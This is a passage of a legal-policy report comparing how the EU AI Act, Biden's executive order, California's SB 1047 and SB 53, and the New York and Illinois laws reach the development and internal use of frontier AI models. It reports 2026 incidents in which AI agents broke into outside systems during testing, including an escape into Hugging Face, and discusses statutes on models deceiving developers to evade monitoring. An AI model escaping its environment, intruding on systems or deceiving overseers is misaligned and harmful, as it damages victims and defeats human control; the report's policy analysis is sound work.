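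The comparison helps in extreme cases, but Pistillo acknowledges that both tests, scale and purpose, are unreliable. Some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's privacy law treats even privately funded applied research as scientific without mentioning scale. Purpose is just as hard to judge, because a theoretical result about how networks learn may look like pure science until the company uses it to train its next model.

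The word "or" in Article 2(6) may also create a loophole. The article excludes AI systems or AI models built solely for science, and Pistillo notes that it might be enough for one of the two to qualify. A company could then build an agent around its general-purpose model solely for research and claim the exclusion for the agent. If courts accepted this, the exclusion would cover one of the internal uses that worry researchers most. The company would still have to show that the agent's work was scientific and not aimed at products, which would be difficult if its job was to improve the company's next commercial model.

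Article 2(8) also creates a timing problem. It excludes development before a model enters service, but a company may use a model while still developing it. Anthropic used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late training, with more staff using them over time. Under Pistillo's reading, the exclusion would end when a model is first used internally in the Union. That rule is workable if a company grants access on a fixed day, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February, but much less so if it lets a few engineers try a new snapshot every week.

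### Duties that begin before release

The Act is clearer about models on their way to the European market. Under Article 51, further duties apply once a general-purpose model passes the 10^25 threshold for "systemic risk". The Act states these duties briefly, and the details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way.

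| Duty | Source | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the Commission that a model meets the threshold or will meet it | Article 52 | Within two weeks of the company knowing |
| Adopt a safety framework | Code | Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before market placement |
| Run lighter evaluations at points set in advance | Code, Measure 1.2 | Throughout the model's life, including development |
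| Go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable | Code, Measure 4.2 | Before further development, market placement or use |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report | Code, Commitment 7 | By market placement, with a possible delay of 15 working days |
| Report serious incidents | Article 55 and the Code | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |

The duty to notify the Commission can begin before training does. According to Recital 112, developers can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it, because they have to reserve chips and data long in advance. The company has to notify the Commission but does not need its permission to continue.

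Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. These risks include those from the model's development, as well as its sale and use. The Code turns this into duties "along the entire model lifecycle". Under Measure 1.2, a company sets its own trigger points for evaluations, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a decision to give more people access. The company must then carry out a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

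Measure 4.2 comes closest to a rule on when to stop development. A signatory may continue developing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. However, the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them. The AI Office can later challenge the company's reasoning, and can do so more effectively when it has the company's evaluation results.

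Most of those results come in the Model Report. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months. Outsiders lack this information about internal use, but the report arrives only when the model reaches the market. Until then, as Kwon and Casper point out, the main document a regulator has for an internal system is the company's general safety framework. If these rules had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would not have had to send the AI Office a report during the first six weeks its staff used the model.

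#### Reporting incidents

The Code's incident reporting rules apply throughout a model's life, so a signatory may have to report a serious incident that occurs during training. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

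The five-day deadline looks well suited to incidents like the 2026 Medicare breach, which OpenAI took 29 days to report. But the deadline runs only from when the company finds out that its model was involved, so it would not have helped with the January break-in that Anthropic discovered more than six months later. Reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, but the Code does not require the company to warn the organisation its model broke into. Since the Act is concerned with systemic risk in the Union, a break-in at an Australian agency probably would not qualify.

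### One model in three situations

Suppose a Californian company trains a model using 12 times the EU's training compute threshold, like the larger model in the earlier calculation. The company connects the model to its code and data centres and uses the resulting agent for AI research.

**Staff use the agent only in California.** The company has not put the agent into service in the Union or placed the model on the Union market. If it has no plans to do either, the Act does not require it to notify the Commission, however capable the model is. Pistillo argues that the Act's rule on output could cover the agent if the Californian researchers send its results to colleagues in Paris, who then use them. But that rule applies to systems, so the company would have few additional duties and the model would remain outside the Act.

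**Staff in Dublin use it as well.** The company has now supplied a system for its own use in the Union. On Pistillo's reading, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market, so the company must give the Commission a notification, a risk assessment and, if it has signed the Code, a Model Report, even though it has sold nothing. The company could argue that the research is purely internal and not essential to any product, or that the agent exists only for scientific research. Its best choice might be to say nothing and block access from Dublin. It would lose some productivity and return to the first situation, but the agent would be no less likely to escape its controls or help a thief.

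**If the company sells the model in the EU**, the Act undisputedly applies to it. If the company planned a European launch from the start, it should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing how large the training run would be. Under the Code, it should have evaluated the model during training and while staff in California were using it, reported serious incidents, and delivered its Model Report by launch. The Code therefore covers months of internal use in California that would fall outside the Act if the company had no European plans.

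Outsiders couldn't tell these situations apart during training, because the difference lies in the company's intentions, which can also change. A company might train a model for its own researchers and decide a year later to sell it in Europe. The AI Office could then ask how the company had managed the risks during that year, and the company could reply that Article 2(8) excluded the work at the time. No court has decided this question either. The most natural reading is that the company must be able to show an adequate assessment by launch, which would push it to keep records but would not make every earlier omission a breach.

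### Who signed the Code

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but it does not cover these duties.

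Articles 52 and 55 still apply to Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but the Code's specific commitments on evaluations during development and on reporting deadlines do not. The AI Office would therefore have to base any case against Meta on the Act's much shorter text. This gap matters more now that a Meta model has broken into another company's systems during testing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

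The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate companies, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though this power is unlikely to extend to models that the Act does not cover.

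The EU amended the Act just before these powers began, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office further powers. None of these measures concerns internal use. The regulation also changed some of the wording of Article 2, but lawyers were still relying on the exclusion for testing in October. The legislators could have settled the question but did not. They finished their work on 8 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

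That break-in was the AI Office's first hard case. OpenAI notified the EU of it under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI may not have thought the Act required this, since a cautious company might report an incident to avoid an argument. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

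By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

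These requests partly solve the circular problem that regulators face with unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so the Commission can question them without first proving that a particular prototype is covered. It can also fine them for giving false or misleading information. A developer with nothing on the European market would be harder to question.

#### Whether the Act covers an escape from testing

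The EU can question a company about what happened during a test more easily than it can punish the company for it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the Act covers testing, which Euronews first reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An agent that escapes from its test environment has not been put into service in any ordinary sense, and Scannell thinks the legislators never imagined the problem. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official said "the AI Act becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

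The comparison gives a reason to hold someone responsible, but it does not identify a rule in the Act. Article 2(1) does not list an effect on the EU market as a ground for applying the Act. The closest ground it lists is the use of a system's output in the Union, which Recital 22 describes as output intended for use there. OpenAI did not intend European customers to receive the output of a break-in. That rule also covers only systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. The text therefore supports Scannell's position on a pure prototype better than the opposing one.

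The Commission has a stronger case for models that were already on the European market or reached it later. Article 55 requires their developers to deal with risks from development and to keep the models secure. The Commission could argue that a company failed in those duties if it let such a model break out of a test, without having to show that the escape itself put anything into service. But the test version may differ from the version on sale, and the company could then say that they were different models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. The internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in would remain the hardest case.

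The Commission has threatened more than fines. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". These powers over market access could hurt a company's revenue and so give it a reason to test more carefully, but withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop its developer from using it in California.

The AI Office's capacity is also limited. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself. An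 open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the means to check companies' computing power figures and evaluation results, which would be most useful before release.

Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December 2026. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the Commission fines either company over a test, an appeal would give the EU's courts their first chance to decide how far the exclusion in Article 2(8) extends. A case about a model's escape might not settle whether the Act covers ordinary internal use, where the model stays in its environment and does the work its developer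 gave it.

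## Two American attempts to regulate training: the 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047

The EU built its rules around the market and left the courts to decide how far back into development they extend. In the United States, the federal government and California have each tried to regulate training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report the large training runs they were planning, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required safety measures before a large training run could begin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

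### Executive Order 14110

An executive order can't create new powers over private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president influence private industry for the sake of national defence. Section 705 authorises the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains that the Commerce Department had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. The department had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

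The order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a powerful model or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

- any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
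- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would have to copy to steal the model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. Such a cluster would need about 12 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who was able to train a covered model, including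 companies that had not said they wanted to.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. The department would then send questions about the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

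Quarterly reporting would have left a small gap. A report due on 15 April would have had to list runs planned up to 15 October. But a company that decided on 20 April to begin a run in May could have waited until 15 July to report it, and would not have had to answer questions until mid-August. This would probably have been rare, since companies plan such large runs well in advance.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists doubted that the order was legal. One argument was that the Defense Production Act exists to promote production, not restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI's memo finds the objections weak but concedes that the order used section 705 aggressively for peacetime and that reporting with no end date was unusual. The choice of statute shaped the proposed rule, which justifies its questions about safety and security mainly by the defence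 industry's need to know whether it can rely on these models. The rule also says the reports could show whether the government should stimulate more development. These are awkward justifications for a rule that was also meant to warn officials about dangerous models.

#### What the order left to the companies

The order did not let anyone stop a training run. A company had to report its plans but did not have to wait for a reply, and the order set no limit on how risky a model could be. It also did not clearly require companies to test their models. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, so a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report.

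A company that reported that its next model would probably be able to attack a power grid would have complied fully with the order. Officials who wanted to prevent the training would have had to persuade the company or find another legal power. The Institute's memo considers whether the government could have used the same Act to reserve chips for companies that met safety conditions, and concludes that this would be unprecedented and unlikely.

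Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The comment period on the Commerce rule had closed just over three months earlier, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised, so the reporting system had produced one survey. Some tasks in a June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the new order's oversight of frontier models is voluntary.

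### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to do more than collect information. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

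The cost test protected small companies, but it would also have excluded models from the law as computing became cheaper. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold, which was to rise with inflation.

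| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training began | Protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers; be able to shut it down promptly; adopt and publish a safety and security protocol |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluating the model | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests; add safeguards; make the model's actions traceable to it |
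| Within 30 days of the first such use or release | Send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |
| Every year | Review the protocol and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |

The protocol resembled the safety frameworks that developers now publish, but the bill set stricter requirements for the protocol's contents. A developer would have had to state its commitments precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it had kept them, and to describe how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full document on request.

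"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

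This second trigger would have covered internal use without the interpretation that the EU's AI Act needs, because writing a company's software or designing its next model is not part of training or evaluating the current one. Had the bill been law in February 2026, and assuming Claude Mythos Preview was above the thresholds, Anthropic would have had to complete its assessment before 24 February, when it gave staff the model to use in their work. By 26 March, 12 days before the public heard of Mythos Preview, the attorney general would have received a signed statement about the harms the model could cause.

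Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during evaluation, so SB 1047's assessment before use would not have applied to them, but its earlier duties on security and shutdown would have. Developers might also have had to report some of the break-ins within 72 hours, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. That increase would have been easier to argue for the escape into Hugging Face than for the break-in at a portal of Medicare statistics. The reports would have gone to California's attorney general, not to the victims.

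SB 1047 would have let developers judge their own models without state approval, though the state could have challenged their judgments afterwards. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, a power that Biden's order did not provide. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million. The court could also have awarded damages.

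The bill would also have required companies that rented out large clusters to check on any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The provider had to verify the customer's identity, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines. Of the bill's provisions, this one best addressed the problem that a regulator can't question developers it doesn't know about.

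### The veto, and whether to regulate models or uses

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that a state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he rejected the bill's way of choosing which models to regulate.

Newsom also argued that the bill covered too little. Smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the largest ones, he said, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". This was a fair criticism of the $100 million test, which would have excluded a cheap model built to design viruses. Biden's order partly addressed this with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. The gap could have been a reason to widen the bill, however. It justifies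 a veto only if covering the largest models would have made people careless about the others, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

Newsom also argued that the bill covered too much, because it imposed strict standards on a large model's "most basic functions". He thought it should have considered whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Wiener replied in a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

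The second complaint is the usual case for regulating uses of AI instead of models. The same model can suggest recipes and screen job applicants. A mistake in a recipe rarely matters much, but a biased screening tool can keep people from getting jobs, and an employment regulator already knows how to investigate that. Rules about uses put the burden where harm is likely and don't burden the recipe app. They also place duties on the company that knows how the model is being used, which may not be the company that trained it.

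Regulating uses works well for discrimination and privacy, but the bill was about other harms. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon does not need a product made for a high-risk sector. If a model can give that help, every product built on it carries the danger unless the safeguards hold, and a thief who steals the weights gets the ability without the safeguards. Regulators enforcing a law on uses also have little to examine during training, when nobody has decided what the model will be for.

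The incidents of 2026 support Wiener's side of this argument. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending, a task few legislators would list as a high-risk use. It did harm because of its capabilities and tendencies. Legislators can also regulate both uses and models, as the EU's AI Act does.

Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. Wiener said it was absurd to say the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. But their support was expert judgement rather than empirical evidence, and the break-ins of 2026 had not yet happened, so Newsom's objection was stronger then than it would be now. The bill would have produced some of the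 missing evidence by requiring test records, incident reports and audits.

### Industry, open models and universities

The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. The opponents included the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, they warned that the bill's liability provisions would stifle small technology companies and that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products. Transformer calls the jail claim misleading. Under the final text, the attorney general could bring civil cases, and a start-up that could not spend $100 million on a training run, or $10 million on fine-tuning, had no duties as a developer.

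Supporters thought the burden on large companies was also modest. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the requirements as having a policy, publishing it and following it. Wiener described the bill as a way to codify commitments that the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That description understates the change, because under the bill a court could have decided after a disaster whether a developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of its rivals. Voluntary commitments carry much less legal risk.

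Critics also worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw access. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights, and other people can then remove the model's safety training. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for what might happen after such modifications, so the developer of an open model would have had to assess how dangerous it was without its safeguards. If it was very dangerous, the developer's only lawful choice might have been not to publish it.

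The bill limited this problem without removing it. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so nobody had to recall a model that others had downloaded. The bill did not count harm from information that ordinary people could already find elsewhere. Someone who spent heavily on fine-tuning an open model became its legal developer. These limits would have protected most open models of 2024, none of which was known to make mass casualties easy, but not a model that did. Supporters could answer that a law against catastrophic harm ought to prevent the release of such a model.

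The risk to academic research was indirect. The bill would seldom have regulated universities, which do not usually spend $100 million on a training run. But academics who study how models work often need the weights, and they depend on companies to publish them. If Meta, for instance, had stopped releasing its largest models to avoid being sued, these researchers would have lost access to them. The size of this loss is hard to estimate because it depended on how cautious the lawyers at a few companies were. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute, partly for academics, but provided no money for it.

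### What later bills left out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. But the law does not require anything before a first training run begins, and it does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause, a change Wiener advertised on social media with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

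CSIS found the shutdown duty in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It describes the duty as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, well beyond anything that negotiators had considered for the EU's AI Act. The nickname "kill switch" may have made it sound more drastic than it was. Each developer, rather than an official, would have decided in its protocol when to shut a model down. Stopping a model suddenly could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on it, and the bill required developers to take this into account.

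The duty was also technically plausible, as OpenAI has since built its central halt system without a law requiring it. According to CSIS, the provision was dropped because it lacked support among the groups that legislators consulted, including AI companies. Wiener had little reason to fight for the provision, because the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 would also decide on its successor.

The experts' report had recommended outside checks, and in July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require independent audits from 2030. They removed the requirement by September in response to opponents' concerns. The same rounds of amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested each change, Wiener's office said it could not answer, only that the governor's office, technology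 companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, so the idea had more political support than California's final text suggests.

SB 53 also omits the duties on companies that rent out computing power, so California has no routine way to discover a developer that has not identified itself. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a right to read the parts of a safety framework that a company had redacted, and SB 53 drops that right. California's Chamber of Commerce had objected even to requiring companies to explain their redactions. SB 53 still covers internal use, but less strictly than SB 1047, which would have required a developer to assess a model before its staff used it. SB 53 requires only periodic summaries of any such assessments, and the state keeps those summaries confidential.

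## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, has become a model for other states. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match most of California's wording, and Illinois borrowed from both for SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

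The California, New York and Illinois laws do not require a company to get permission before it trains a model. They regulate development indirectly, by requiring the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that nobody outside the company uses, and then to do what they wrote. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) refers to guardrails on "the development of frontier artificial intelligence models", but most of SB 53's firm deadlines come at release or after an accident.

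| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
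| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, so a company can come under all three laws while its model is still in training.

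Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clause in each statute applies only to large developers, so smaller ones would not face those fines for ignoring these duties.

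The revenue test also brings back market activity as a condition for regulation. Suppose a start-up raises $10 billion from investors, trains a model above the threshold and uses it only for its own research. It may have no revenue, in which case it would not have to produce a safety framework or summaries for the state. It would not have to produce a release report either, because it never releases anything. The best-known developers sell products and easily pass the $500 million mark, so for now this gap matters mainly for newcomers.

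The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to enact any changes.

### Safety frameworks and release reports

A large developer's framework must address ten subjects. Several concern models still inside the company: how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

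The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or releasing a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk even if its developer never releases it.

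The statutes list the subjects a developer's framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A company must run the tests it promises, whether that means testing every model before staff use it or running a single test a year. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to promise little. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop a promised test on 1 March, give staff the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March.

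New York's law may be stricter in practice. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office can add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, so it could ask for more information about internal models without new legislation.

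The release report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

All three statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for helping to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore hand a prototype to an outside testing firm without publishing anything.

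### Internal use

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and SB 53 was already in force. Assuming that the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic's framework had to explain how the company would review risk before extensive internal use. But the statute did not require Anthropic to tell anyone when staff got the model on 24 February. The first public disclosure with a fixed deadline was a release report, due on 7 April because outside partners got access that day for defensive security work, which was use by a third party.

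The confidential summaries might have reached the state earlier or later than that. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, normally every three months. If Anthropic's had been due on 31 March, the state could have had it a week before the announcement. If the previous summary had gone out on 23 February, the next would have been due around 23 May, more than six weeks after the announcement.

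The word "any" also weakens the duty, because the statute requires a summary of whatever assessments the company has made without saying how often it must make them or what they must measure. A large developer could hardly avoid making any, since it must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal use. But it can still decide that one assessment covers several months and many versions of a model.

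Few officials will read the summaries. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. SB 53 expressly lets the state share incident reports with the federal government and other agencies, but it has no express provision for sharing the summaries. New York's office may share both. California's omission could matter if a summary described a hacking capability that a federal agency ought to know about.

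### Incident reports

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours. Their deadline starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait until it has finished investigating. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

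The difference between 15 days and 72 hours matters less than the definition of an incident, which is the same in all three states:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

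On the published facts, most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not have been reportable under this list. They caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That leaves deception, the only item that doesn't require harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a software flaw, which defeated a control but was not obviously deceptive. A prosecutor might still find deception in the logs of one of these incidents.

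New York's shorter deadline would therefore have done little for Services Australia after the Medicare breach. The reports also go to the state, not the victim. Under this definition, even the theft of a frontier model's weights would not require a report until someone got hurt.

### Registration, whistleblowers and penalties

New York and Illinois come closest to putting a condition on training, with almost identical rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces New York's rule, which bars large frontier developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in the state without a current disclosure statement and a payment towards the cost of supervision. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither statute requires it to list any models or describes a procedure for refusing it, so the requirement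 is weaker than a licence.

Registration helps with part of the circular problem regulators face, because it obliges companies to identify themselves. It starts in January in both New York and Illinois, and each state will publish a list of the companies. California has no equivalent. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid assessment.

California bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made the report monthly and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed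 the employee anyway.

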